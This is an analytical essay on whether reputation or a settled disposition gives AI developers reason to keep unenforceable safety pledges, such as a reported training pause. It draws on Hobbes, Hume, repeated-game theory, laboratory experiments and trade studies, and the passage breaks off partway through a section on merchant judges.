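# Reputation and disposition as reasons for AI developers to keep their commitments

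## The problem: why keep a promise that no one can enforce?

Companies that build advanced AI systems publicly promise to pause training, share safety findings, let outsiders test a model, or hold a model back until its safeguards are ready. Courts don't enforce most of these promises, but rivals, governments, employees and customers act on them and need some way to judge which ones will be kept. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about why anyone should keep a promise that nobody can enforce, and game theorists have expressed their arguments mathematically. Some answer that an agent that breaks a promise loses chances to deal with others later. Others answer that an agent can have a settled disposition to keep its word, and can do better because of it.

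A commitment, or promise, is an undertaking about future conduct that others may rely on. A developer breaches a promise by failing to keep it after others have relied on it, and withdraws a promise by openly taking it back in advance.

### A pledge to wait

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company will extend the delay if its safety progress by January is not satisfactory.

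The exact wording of the promise matters. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, *could* extend the delay on that condition, which does not commit the company to wait as "will" would. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but a company might delay release while training at full speed. The strongest version would be a pledge not to train the next model until its safeguards are ready. Why would a developer break that pledge?

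A developer that waits loses ground to its rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

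A company can benefit from a promise before it has to keep it. A safety-minded engineer may join, a legislator may hold off on a harsher bill, and a rival may slow down too. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading less than two weeks after a stock market debut is weak evidence of the cause. Once others have acted on the pledge, the company has already gained much of what it could from promising, but keeping the promise would still mean waiting. Anthropic described the resulting temptation earlier in 2026, when it argued, as Quartz (2026) reported, that developers can hide training runs far more easily than governments can hide missile silos, that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", and that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead.

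A developer can be tempted to break such a promise even if it isn't greedy. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, imagines a developer that puts the chance of a good outcome at about 80% if it builds powerful AI quickly itself and about 60% if anyone else does. By those estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. For the same reason, the developer might believe it serves the public by quietly continuing while others stop.

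A developer can escape a commitment more openly by withdrawing it, as Anthropic has done. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes its first version, of September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without conditions on safety. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause development. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy with a third version of what it calls a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). PC Gamer reported that the pause commitment had been dropped because of competition from other developers. Anthropic published the change itself, but anyone who had taken a job or softened a demand because of the old wording had still relied on it.

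### Hobbes's Foole and Hume's farmers

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes has a character called the Foole argue for breaking promises. The Foole grants that people make covenants, that they sometimes break them, and that others may call this injustice. He doubts only that injustice is always unreasonable, since each man is responsible for his own preservation and contentment. His favourite case is a breach so profitable that it puts the breaker beyond the power of other men, such as one that wins him a kingdom.

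Hobbes holds that there is no valid covenant when neither side has performed and no power can compel them to. The Foole's question therefore arises only when the other party has already done its share or some power can force performance. If two developers announced a joint pause that no one could enforce, the question would arise for one of them only once the other had stopped.

Hobbes replies that the Foole must defend breaking a promise by what he could reasonably expect to follow, because a lucky accident does not make a foreseeably ruinous choice wise. The Foole can expect exile, since a man who shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join or stay in an alliance only through their mistake. Nobody survives a state of general hostility without allies, and he cannot sensibly stake his safety on other people's mistakes. Hobbes adds that a rebel cannot reasonably expect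 to win the kingdom, and that by winning it he would teach others to take it from him in the same way.

Both parts of Hobbes's answer depend on facts. He writes that a man who breaks his covenant thereby "declareth" his opinion of covenants, but a man who breaks it secretly reveals no opinion. His answer about the kingdom depends on how likely a rebellion is to succeed, and a developer might think an unassailable lead more likely than Hobbes thought a successful rebellion.

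The Scottish philosopher David Hume described this problem from the point of view of the party who must act first. In his *Of the obligation of promises* (1740), a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, one farmer's corn is ripe today and a neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if the neighbour helped today and received help tomorrow. But the neighbour feels no kindness for the first farmer and knows that the first farmer feels none in return, so the neighbour expects to work for nothing. Each leaves the other to work alone, and both lose their harvests. The bargain fails because the neighbour expects a promise to be broken, even though no one breaks one. In the same way, a rival that doubts an AI developer's pledge will not slow down.

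Hume's remedy is the phrase "I promise", since he had no hope of making people kinder. Someone who says it accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails, which gives him a new motive to keep his word, whereas someone who only announces a resolution reports a motive he already has. Hume concludes that interest is the first obligation to keep promises. A moral sentiment in favour of keeping them develops later, through concern for the public interest, education and the efforts of politicians. *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, gives a reason why Hume needs this later stage: in a large society most people never learn that someone has broken his word, so self-interest stops being a reliable motive.

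Vanderschraaf (2007), in *Covenants and reputations*, treats Hobbes and Hume as giving the same reputational answer and tests when it works. He stresses that the penalty is for "offensive" violators, who cheat a partner that was going to keep the covenant. Hobbes and Hume both excuse a party that declines to keep a covenant because it cannot expect the other side to. Vanderschraaf also reports a problem that commentators on Hobbes have noticed. If the reply to the Foole succeeded completely, people would not need a government to enforce covenants, but Hobbes thought that they did.

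### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Game theorists model the farmers' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose developers A and B have each promised to hold back for a year. In Vanderschraaf's version, each party gets 1 if both keep their promises, and a party that cheats a partner who performs gets 1 + *g*. The temptation, *g*, is the extra one-time gain from breach. Let *g* be 1, and suppose the cheated party loses 1 and both get 0 if both breach. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

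| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A breaks it** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 2 by breaking its own and 1 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 0 by breaking and −1 by keeping. A therefore gains 1 by breaking its promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both developers follow their own interest, each gets 0, though each would get 1 if both kept their promises. Rasmusen, in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, uses payoffs of 10, 5, 0 and −5, five times those here.

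The problem remains if the parties move in turn, as the farmers do. If A performs first, B gets 2 by doing nothing and 1 by performing, so B does nothing. A foresees this and also does nothing, since performing first would leave A with −1 instead of 0.

The payoffs are assumptions about the developers and may be wrong. If A believes that training without safeguards would probably end in disaster for A as well, the payoff of 2 is too high. If it is below 1, A would rather hold back as long as B does, so A needs no threat to keep its promise if B keeps its own.

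Everything so far concerns a single encounter. In a repeated game, the same parties, or parties who know each other's record, face the same kind of choice repeatedly, and each can respond to what the other did before. Rasmusen describes the "grim" strategy, under which a player cooperates until someone defects and then always defects. Against a grim opponent, a breaker collects 2 once and 0 in every later year, while a keeper collects 1 every year. The influence of those later years on the present choice is called the shadow of the future. Its strength depends on the discount factor, δ, which measures how much next year's payoff counts today and is 0.9 in the running example. The folk theorem, a family of results about patient players, generalizes this reasoning.

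Hobbes and Hume had a milder punishment in mind than cheating the offender in return. Vanderschraaf therefore adds a third option, boycott, in which a player refuses to deal at all and both players get 0. When players punish cheating by boycott, an onlooker can tell that any double-cross is a breach, whereas if they punished it by cheating in return, a double-cross could also be a reprisal. For AI developers, the equivalent would be rivals, governments or recruits declining the next agreement.

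### Incentive and disposition

An incentive to keep a promise depends on the situation, including who is watching and how many years of dealings remain. A disposition is a settled tendency to keep promises, even when breaking a particular one would be to the promiser's advantage. Hobbes drew this distinction when he wrote that a just man takes all the care he can to act justly, while an unjust man who behaves well out of fear is still unjust, because his will follows "the apparent benefit" of the act. Both men keep their promises when doing so benefits them, so an observer can't tell from those promises which kind of man made them.

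Amodei (2026) appeals to both incentive and disposition in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Their incentive is to recruit talented people. Amodei also writes that he thinks AI can be built safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He attaches no reward to stopping, so a reader who believes him is relying on a disposition. In a company, that disposition has to lie in its leaders, its internal rules and the staff who would resign or speak out.

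The reputational answer is that developers keep promises because they expect to need trust later, from rivals in the next agreement, from regulators, and from engineers they hope to hire. Someone can then judge a promise by what the developer would gain or lose by breaking it, without assessing the developer's character. Afterimage, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argues this way that faking the November delay now would throw away trust for very minor gains. Afterimage makes an exception if superintelligence is less than a few months away, when the prize, like the Foole's kingdom, could be large enough to outweigh the lost trust.

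Defenders of dispositions think an agent can have reason to keep a promise even where this answer gives none. An agent that others know to be reliable can enter bargains closed to one that keeps its word only when doing so benefits it. On this view, it is therefore rational for an agent to be reliable and to keep its promise even when breaking it would benefit the agent more. The philosopher David Gauthier argued this for agents disposed to cooperate with others like themselves, even in a single encounter. Functional decision theory, a more recent account of rational choice, supports a similar conclusion. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted.

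### Three senses of "redundant"

If reputation does its work, a disposition may seem redundant. Whether it is depends on what one wanted it for.

If developers have kept only promises that were in their interest to keep, the fear of losing trust can explain their whole record, and a disposition to keep promises adds nothing to the explanation. Keeping a promise against their interest would be strong evidence of such a disposition if they did so in secret or expected no further dealings with the other party. In Hume's account, self-interest starts the practice of promising, and moral sentiment later helps to sustain it.

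A justification differs from an explanation, because the cause of an act need not be a good reason for it. An engineer may keep a pledge out of habit, which explains the act, but the value of a good reputation may still justify it. Hobbes's reply to the Foole is a self-interested justification of this kind, so it applies only where breaking a promise risks a penalty. If a developer could be certain that breaking a commitment would stay secret and do it no harm, reputation would give it no reason to keep the commitment. A defender of dispositions has to provide a different reason.

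Someone deciding whether to rely on a promise needs to know whether the two answers ever lead to different conclusions about keeping it. Both favor keeping the promise when a breach would be visible and future dealings are worth more than the gain from breaking it. They can differ when the breach stays hidden, when no later dealings remain, or when the breach itself puts the breaker out of reach. If such cases never arose, a disposition would add no practical guidance, even if philosophers still disagreed about the reasons for keeping promises.

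### The order of checks

An outsider can examine a developer's incentives more easily than its character, so it makes sense to start with incentives and consider disposition only where incentives give too little reason to keep the promise. Once it is clear what the developer promised and to whom, the checks are as follows.

1. Calculate whether future dealings are worth more to the developer than the one-time gain from breach.
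2. Find out who would see a breach and which of them would punish it. Under StanislavKrym's post a commenter called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a model and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. An outsider cannot easily tell.
3. Look for a last period, after which the developer has no dealings left to lose.
4. Recalculate if a breach could win a position that nobody is able to punish.
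5. Consider Gauthier's case for being a promise-keeper.
6. Consider the case from functional decision theory, which rests on different premises.
7. Test whether a disposition changes the prediction or only redescribes the incentive.
8. Set the result against what developers have done with their earlier promises.
9. Where reputation falls short, see whether bonds, inspection or law can make up the difference.

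## Step 1: Calculate whether future dealings outweigh the gain from breach

The first check uses the assumptions most favourable to reputation: everyone sees the breach, the dealings could always continue for another year, and nobody cooperates again with a developer that breaks its promise. If the gain from breach still outweighs the value of future dealings, reputation alone will not give the developer enough reason to keep the promise.

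### The basic condition

Suppose a developer and its partners keep their promises every year. The developer gets 1 each year, but next year's 1 is worth δ today, the following year's is worth δ², and so on. Call the total V. The stream starting next year is the same one delayed by a year, so it is worth δV today. That means V = 1 + δV, which gives V = 1/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, V is 10, of which 1 comes from this year and 9 from all later years.

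A developer that breaks its promise gets 1 + *g* this year and 0 in every later year. Keeping the promise pays when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + *g*.

Subtracting 1 from both sides gives

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *g*.

The left side is today's value of keeping promises in all later years, and the right side is the gain from breach. Solving for δ, the weight the developer puts on next year, gives δ ≥ *g*/(1 + *g*).

| Temptation (*g*) | Total from breach | Total from keeping, at δ = 0.9 | Least δ at which keeping pays | Result at δ = 0.9 |
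|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.50 | Keep |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 0.75 | Keep |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | Either |
| 20 | 21 | 10 | 0.95 | Break |

In the running example, where *g* is 1, keeping the commitment is clearly better. Breach would be better only if the developer valued a benefit next year at less than half the same benefit this year. Rasmusen puts the critical discount rate for this case at 100% a year.

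The comparison gives the same result every year unless *g* or δ changes. A developer can therefore keep a promise for years and then break it in the year the temptation jumps from 3 to 20, without any change in its character. The largest temptation that future dealings can outweigh also rises steeply with δ, from 4 when δ is 0.8 to 9 when it is 0.9 and 19 when it is 0.95.

Breach is harder to deter when partners forgive it. If they refuse to cooperate for one year and then start afresh, the breaker loses only 0.9, which is less than the 1 it gained. If they refuse for two years, it loses 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is enough to deter a breach that gains 1. Deterring a breach that gains 3 takes four years of refusal, and deterring one that gains 9 takes permanent refusal.

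The partners must also be willing to carry out the punishment. Under the grim strategy, they are willing in the narrow sense that once each side expects the other to break every promise, neither gains by keeping one. Tit for tat, which copies whatever the other party did last time, doesn't give players this incentive to punish in the version without discounting that Rasmusen examines. A player who retaliates sets off an endless alternation of breaches and would do better to overlook the first one. Even after cooperation breaks down under the grim strategy, both sides would gain from a fresh start, so a developer may reasonably hope for forgiveness.

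### The folk theorem

The condition above covers one arrangement, in which both parties always keep their promises, while the folk theorem covers nearly all the others. The theorem got its name because several game theorists worked it out independently in the early 1950s. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give a well-known later version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*.

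Let *v*ᵢ be party *i*'s average yearly payoff under some arrangement. Let *m*ᵢ be its minimax payoff, the most it can secure for itself when all the others try to hold it down:

*m*ᵢ = min (over the others' strategies) max (over *i*'s own strategies) of *i*'s payoff.

Suppose the parties can produce the payoffs *v* by some pattern of play, and *v*ᵢ > *m*ᵢ for every party. Then, by the theorem, there is a δ\* below 1 such that the parties can sustain *v* in equilibrium whenever δ lies between δ\* and 1. In an equilibrium, each party's plan is a best reply to the others' plans. Stronger versions of the theorem require the plans to remain best replies after any breach, which rules out threats that a party would have no reason to carry out.

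The theorem requires dealings with no known last round and parties who are patient enough and can see what the others did. For three or more players, Rasmusen adds the condition that the others must be able to punish an offender without punishing themselves. A joint pause among several AI developers could fail this condition. If one developer breaks the pause and the rest punish it by resuming their own training, they also lose the benefit of one another's restraint. Refusing to share findings with the offender would be a more targeted punishment.

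In the running example, each party's minimax payoff is 0, because a party that always breaks its promises can never get less. Permanent promise-keeping gives each party 1 a year and so qualifies. So does an arrangement in which developer B always keeps its promises while developer A breaks its own every third year, which gives B an average of one third a year. B's prospects are worst at the start of a year in which A will cheat it. Even then, with δ at 0.9, B puts up with the cheating because its payoffs from that point on are worth about 2.6, compared with 0 if it walks away.

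Universal distrust is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. If B is going to break every promise, A can do no better than break its own. Rasmusen considers it meaningless to say that a particular behaviour arises in equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, because almost any behaviour does. The theorem shows that promise-keeping can last once it exists, but gives no reason to expect it to arise.

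Can the parties overcome distrust by talking? Suppose each must either keep its promises until someone breaks one or break them from the start. With δ at 0.9 and *g* at 1, the totals over all years are as follows, with A's first.

| | B keeps until someone breaks | B always breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps until someone breaks** | 10, 10 | −1, 2 |
| **A always breaks** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each party now does best by matching what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who must choose between a shared stag and a hare of their own. The economist Binmore (2007) uses it in *The Origins of Fair Play* to show why assurances alone don't help. A gains by persuading B to trust it whether A means to keep its word (10 instead of −1) or to cheat (2 instead of 0). A will therefore give the same assurance either way, so B learns nothing from it.

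Hume's remedy works only where people already expect one another to penalize broken promises. An outsider can therefore learn little from a developer's pledge unless some group of rivals, officials or engineers already treats a broken pledge as a reason to stop dealing with whoever broke it.

### Binmore's social contract

Binmore uses repeated dealings to explain far more than bargains between traders. He describes a society's social contract as the set of common understandings that lets its members settle on one of the many equilibria in their "game of life". It needs no outside enforcer because every member is already doing as well as possible given what the others do. This is true even in a society with courts, because judges and police officers are players too, and the law stops working if their duties conflict with their own incentives. *Reciprocity and the Social Contract* (Binmore,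 2004) also derives trust, responsibility and authority from models that contain only equilibria of indefinitely repeated games.

Binmore gives the Antwerp diamond market as an example of the grim strategy. Traders pass stones to one another for inspection without written contracts, and they permanently shut out anyone suspected of misconduct. A dealer in New York's similar antiques market said, "The ones who betray you, bye-bye." But Binmore thinks punishments are usually mild among people who live and work together, since the next offender may be oneself or a friend. People first greet the offender more gruffly, then laugh at him, then stop talking to him, and expel him only as a last step. AI developers hire from the same pool of researchers and sit on the same industry bodies, so they seem more like people who work together than like diamond traders facing a stranger. If so, the basic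 condition, which assumes permanent punishment, overstates the penalty for a breach.

The folk theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium a society will reach. Binmore argues that fairness norms evolved to select one from the many, much as custom determines which side of the road people drive on. These norms influence how power is balanced but cannot replace power. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* adds that cultural transmission and competition between groups favour conventions with efficient outcomes. This process needs many groups and a long time. AI developers are only a handful of companies a few years into their rivalry, so there is no guarantee that they have reached a good equilibrium.

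Some critics think the theory leaves out too much of human nature. *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* argues that people, unlike the self-regarding players in Binmore's models, evolved an emotional attachment to reciprocity and to their own group. Such people would keep some promises even when the gain from breach outweighs the value of future dealings.

Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, replies that people bring habits from everyday life into the laboratory. Somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play a single prisoner's dilemma, but most of them stop when they play such games repeatedly against new opponents. In two surveys of experiments on contributions to a common fund, about 90% of subjects ended up giving nothing. Binmore also cites the Orma, an East African people who gave generously in one such experiment. The anthropologist's assistants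 immediately recognised the game as *harambee*, the village custom of collecting for projects such as schools, which the villagers enforce strictly among themselves.

Both sides accept that people often cooperate at first without a selfish reason, but they disagree about how much of this cooperation lasts as people gain experience. A large company with lawyers and strategists is probably closer to Binmore's experienced player than to a newcomer. Binmore also rejects Gauthier's claim that a disposition can do what repetition cannot. Step 5 covers that dispute.

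### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can test the basic condition by setting *g* and δ themselves. Pairs of subjects play a prisoner's dilemma for money, and after each round the game continues with a known probability, which serves as δ. When one game ends, each subject starts another, usually with a new partner. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. It mainly analyzes what subjects did in the first round of each game.

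Subjects respond to the condition more strongly as they gain experience. In their first game, 51% cooperated where the condition held and 34% where it failed. By the fifteenth game, the figures were 53% and 17%. The gap widened mainly because cooperation fell where the condition failed. Even with experience, only about half of subjects cooperated where it held.

One experiment in the pool used the same numbers as the running example: δ of 0.9, a temptation of 1 and a loss of 1 for the cheated party. In the seventh game, 70% of its subjects cooperated in the first round. The figure was 87% in an experiment with the same δ and a temptation of one third, and 30% in one with a temptation of 2.57. The basic condition would allow a temptation of up to 9, so cooperation fell well before the temptation reached that limit.

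Dal Bó and Fréchette trace much of the shortfall to a loss that the condition leaves out, the one a party suffers when it keeps its promise and the other side breaks its own. A party that is unsure of its partner has to weigh that loss. Let *p* be the chance that the partner will keep its promises until someone breaks one, and 1 − *p* the chance that it will always break them. In the running example, keeping is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) and breaking is worth 2*p*. Keeping is better when *p* is at least 1/9, so a little trust is enough. If the cheated party's loss rises from 1 to 8, *p* must be at least 1/2, even though *g* and δ are unchanged.

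Experimental subjects behave as this reasoning suggests. When cooperating was worthwhile even for someone who gave their partner only a 50% chance of cooperating, 63% of subjects cooperated by the fifteenth game, compared with 20% when it wasn't. One experiment with a δ of 0.75, a temptation of 1 and a loss of 8 comfortably met the basic condition, yet very few subjects cooperated. For an AI developer, the corresponding loss is the ground it gives up by pausing while a rival keeps training. In a close race, that loss may undermine a joint pause more than the temptation does.

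Trust also carries over from one dealing to the next. A subject whose last partner had cooperated on the first move was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next partner, who was probably a different person. Similarly, a breach by one developer could make others less willing to rely on a third party.

These experiments tested cooperation rather than promises, and subjects knew δ and the payoffs exactly. Subjects also responded more to δ as they gained experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increases cooperation by only 13 points in the first game but by 61 points in the fifteenth. AI developers have made few major pledges to one another, and few of those have run their course, so their behaviour may depend less on the prospect of future dealings than an experienced subject's does.

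### What Kenyan rose exporters do

Kenyan rose exporters and their foreign buyers face the same choice with real money at stake. Exporters sell roses at auction in the Netherlands or directly to foreign buyers, and no court effectively enforces the direct deals. A buyer can refuse to pay and claim that the flowers arrived in poor condition. A seller can divert promised roses to the auction when prices there are high. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, used customs records of every shipment over four seasons to measure how much the parties could have gained by breaking deals they kept.

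If a seller and a buyer both kept their word in the week when cheating would have paid most, their future dealings must have been worth at least as much to them as the gain from cheating. For each relationship, the researchers identified the week in which the promised roses had the highest value at auction prices. For about 40% of relationships, this was the week of Valentine's Day. In the season before January 2008, the average relationship withstood a temptation equal to 384% of its average weekly revenue. For the seller alone, the figure was 161%.

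These figures are in weeks of revenue, while *g* is in years of the value of kept promises, so they need converting before they can be used in the condition. If, for illustration, the two sides together gained 10% of revenue from dealing directly, 3.84 weeks of revenue would equal about 38 weeks of that gain, or a *g* of roughly 0.7. That temptation is much smaller than the *g* of 9 that a δ of 0.9 could in theory support.

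The traders seem to have promised about as much as their relationship could support. When auction prices in the peak week were 10% higher than expected, the quantity traded was about 9% lower, which left the total temptation to break the deal almost unchanged. The estimate is imprecise, but it also appears that no more relationships ended when prices were high. Traders facing more temptation apparently made smaller deals instead of breaking them. A judge might look for the same pattern in AI, where a developer under pressure may offer a pause of weeks, which is easier to believe but less valuable than an open-ended one.

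The estimated value of a relationship rose by about half with each doubling of the number of past shipments. The basic condition doesn't explain this rise, because its model treats the future as worth the same every year. Macchiavello and Morjaria's explanation is that each delivery makes the buyer more confident in the seller's reliability, meaning its ability to deliver rather than its honesty.

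Violence after Kenya's disputed election of December 2007 tested the explanation. Exporters in the affected regions lost half their workers on average and could not supply everyone. They favoured buyers they had dealt with for a moderate length of time over both the newest and the oldest. A new relationship wasn't yet worth much effort, and in an old one the seller had already proved itself, so a missed delivery during a crisis would hardly change the buyer's mind. A developer with a long record of kept promises might likewise feel free to break one when it has a good excuse, so a long record doesn't always mean a strong incentive to keep a particular promise.

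The method ignores disposition by assuming that traders kept their word only to protect future dealings. If some sellers delivered out of honesty, the value of the relationship was only part of why they resisted temptation, and the method overestimates that value.

### Estimating the numbers for a developer

Applying the condition to an AI developer requires the yearly value of being trusted, the one-time gain from breach and the discount factor. The yearly value is how much better off the developer is in a year with trust than in a year without it. A rose exporter who cheats a buyer can still sell at auction. Likewise, a developer that breaks a safety pledge can still sell access to its models, so it stands to lose only the extra hiring and dealings that trust would have brought.

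Suppose a breach would bring a developer a one-time gain of $6 billion. If trust is worth $2 billion a year to the developer, *g* is 3 and the promise holds at a δ of 0.9. If trust is worth only $500 million a year, *g* is 12 and the promise fails, even though the gain from breach is the same.

To estimate the gain from breach, a judge can start with the sales and lead the developer would lose by delaying. The judge can also use the Kenyan method and look at the largest temptation to break its word that the developer has resisted so far. This is harder to measure in AI, because roses have a weekly auction price and a six-week lead has no quoted price. The judge should separately estimate what the developer would lose if it waited and its rivals did not, since the laboratory results show that this loss also matters.

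Part of the discount factor is easy to calculate. A company that demands a return of 10% a year values next year's money at about 0.91 of this year's. The chance that the dealings stop altogether lowers this figure further, and is harder to estimate because it depends on how the race develops (Step 3). Dal Bó and Fréchette list both the discount factor and the chance of continuing among the quantities that are hard to observe outside a laboratory.

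The weakest estimates are therefore the yearly value of trust and the chance that dealings will continue. Higher values of either favor keeping the promise, so a developer that wants others to believe its pledge has reason to overstate both. A judge who can't estimate them precisely can instead calculate how much breach would have to be worth for the promise to fail. If δ is between 0.8 and 0.95, that threshold is between 4 and 19 years of trust. A few weeks' head start on an ordinary product is probably worth less than 4 years of trust, but a lead that rivals could never close might be worth more than 19.

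## Step 2: Check who would see a breach and who would punish it

A developer can hide a training run or skip a promised test, and some of the people who find out may not mind. In both cases the developer loses less from a breach than under Step 1's assumption that everyone sees the breach at once and then refuses to deal with the developer.

### Detection and delay

Let the detection probability, *q*, be the chance that a breach becomes known to those able to punish it. Suppose a developer breaks its promise this year and plans to keep it from next year on. If the breach comes to light, the developer gets 0 in every later year. Otherwise it goes on getting 1 a year. Its expected loss is *q* times the value of all later years, so keeping the promise pays when

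*q*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *g*, or equivalently δ ≥ *g*/(*g* + *q*).

Vanderschraaf proves a more general version of this condition. If *q* is 1, it becomes the basic condition from Step 1. In the running example, all later years together are worth 9, so *q* has to be at least 1/9. At exactly 1/9, neither cheating once nor cheating every year gains anything. A developer that takes 2 every year, with a one-in-nine chance of exposure each time, can expect a total of 10, the same as from keeping its promise.

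Exposure usually takes several steps, so even a chance of 0.11 can be hard to reach. Suppose an employee has a 50% chance of noticing the breach, a 50% chance of speaking up if so, and a 40% chance of then convincing anyone. Then *q* is 0.10, which is too low to keep the developer to its promise. The necessary *q* rises when the developer has fewer dealings to lose. If it needs other people's trust only every other year, its later dealings are worth half as much, and *q* must be at least 0.22.

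Exposure may also come late. Suppose a breach continues, as when a developer secretly trains through a long pause, and brings in an extra *g* every year. If the breach stays hidden for *L* years, the developer gets 1 + *g* in each of them and 0 afterwards, a total of (1 + *g*)(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is at least as much when

δᴸ ≥ *g*/(1 + *g*).

In the running example, breaking the promise is worth 9.4 if the breach stays hidden for six years and 10.4 if it stays hidden for seven. Keeping the promise is worth 10, so the threat of exposure works if discovery takes six years but not if it takes seven.

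| Temptation (*g*) | Least *q* at δ = 0.9 | Longest a continuing breach can stay hidden before it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 10 years |
| 1 | 0.11 | 6 years |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2 years |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1 year |

A delay in exposure matters much less when a breach benefits the developer only once. If exposure after 21 years were certain, it would still deter a breach with a single gain of 1, because the trust lost from then on is worth about 1.1 today. An outsider should therefore check whether a hidden breach would keep benefiting the developer. Secret training would, because each month adds to the developer's lead, while skipping a test saves the cost of that test once.

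### Why shunning needs a public record

The members of Vanderschraaf's imagined community meet in pairs, often with a new partner. Each can perform, double-cross or boycott. In a single encounter, both boycott if double-crossing each other would leave them even slightly worse off.

When meetings repeat, members can do better if each is labeled innocent or guilty. Everyone starts out innocent. A member becomes guilty by failing to perform with an innocent partner or by dealing with a guilty one, even honestly. Under the strategy that Vanderschraaf names after Hume, members perform with the innocent and boycott the guilty. He proves that if members are patient enough and the others follow this strategy, nobody gains by departing from it. This works even if no two members ever meet twice, because a cheat's next partner can deliver the punishment.

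The rule against dealing with the guilty stops bystanders from quietly trading with an offender whom everyone else shuns. AI developers' partners face no such rule, so a company that keeps buying from a developer that has broken a pledge has little reason to fear losing its own customers.

The strategy works only if everyone knows the labels. In the model, a breach leads with probability *q* to a public announcement, which Vanderschraaf calls a "broadcast". The announcement creates common knowledge, meaning that every member knows who is guilty, knows that the others know, and so on. Without an announcement, even the victim keeps performing with the cheat, because a victim who boycotted alone would seem to be refusing an innocent partner, and the others might then consider the victim guilty. A company that learns privately that an AI developer has broken a joint agreement is in a similar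 position. If it leaves the agreement and cannot prove the breach, others may blame it for the collapse.

The record also has to be accurate. If guilt is permanent and members make mistakes at a steady rate, however low, guilt eventually spreads until everyone boycotts everyone else. False announcements can destroy cooperation too. More forgiving strategies avoid some of this damage but require a fuller record, because members have to know when each offender became guilty to know when to end the boycott.

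### What gossip can and cannot do

Vanderschraaf next replaces the public announcements with gossip among members. His theorems do not cover this case, so he ran computer simulations, starting from a model that Gaylord and D'Andria published in 1998. Players wander over a grid of 50 by 50 squares, 70% of them occupied, and two players deal when they face each other. Half the players are "Humeans", who perform unless the partner is on their personal blacklist. Humeans swap blacklists with the players they deal with, so the names of cheats spread. The other half are "Fooles", named after Hobbes's character. The payoffs are the same as in the running example, except that a cheated player loses 2 and two players who cheat each other lose 1 each.

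In the first simulation, the Fooles cheated everyone they could and told the truth about it. Other players learned of this, and over 500 rounds the Fooles did far worse than the Humeans. In the second, the Fooles cheated at random a third of the time and added their victims' names to the blacklists they passed on. Humeans who believed them then shunned innocent players, including those who could have warned them about the Fooles. These Fooles did better than the Humeans throughout.

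Unlike the other Fooles, the more successful ones lied, and they also cheated less often. Further simulations of 1,000 rounds suggest that cheating less often mattered too. When lying Fooles cheated three quarters of the time, they lost their advantage by about round 600. The mix of players also mattered. The Humeans eventually overtook Fooles who lied and cheated a third of the time when three quarters of the players were Humeans, but the Humeans' average total was always below zero when three quarters were Fooles of this kind. Even truthful gossip did not protect the Humeans when 95% of the players were Fooles.

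The simulated players are crude. Humeans believe every blacklist they receive and never change their strategy, so the simulations show that gossip can fail, but not how often it would. Still, a developer could imitate the successful Fooles by keeping most of its promises and discrediting the few people who know about the ones it broke. If a former employee alleges a breach and the company calls the employee unreliable, most listeners can't tell who is right.

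### The merchant judge

Telling everyone about every dealing would take a lot of work. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) describe an easier remedy, a judge who keeps a record that traders can consult. In their model, no two traders meet twice, and without the judge nobody knows a partner's past, so everyone cheats. With the judge, each trade goes as follows.

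1. Each trader pays a fee to ask whether the partner has failed to pay an earlier judgment.
2. If both have paid the fee and have clean records, they trade honestly. Otherwise they refuse to trade.
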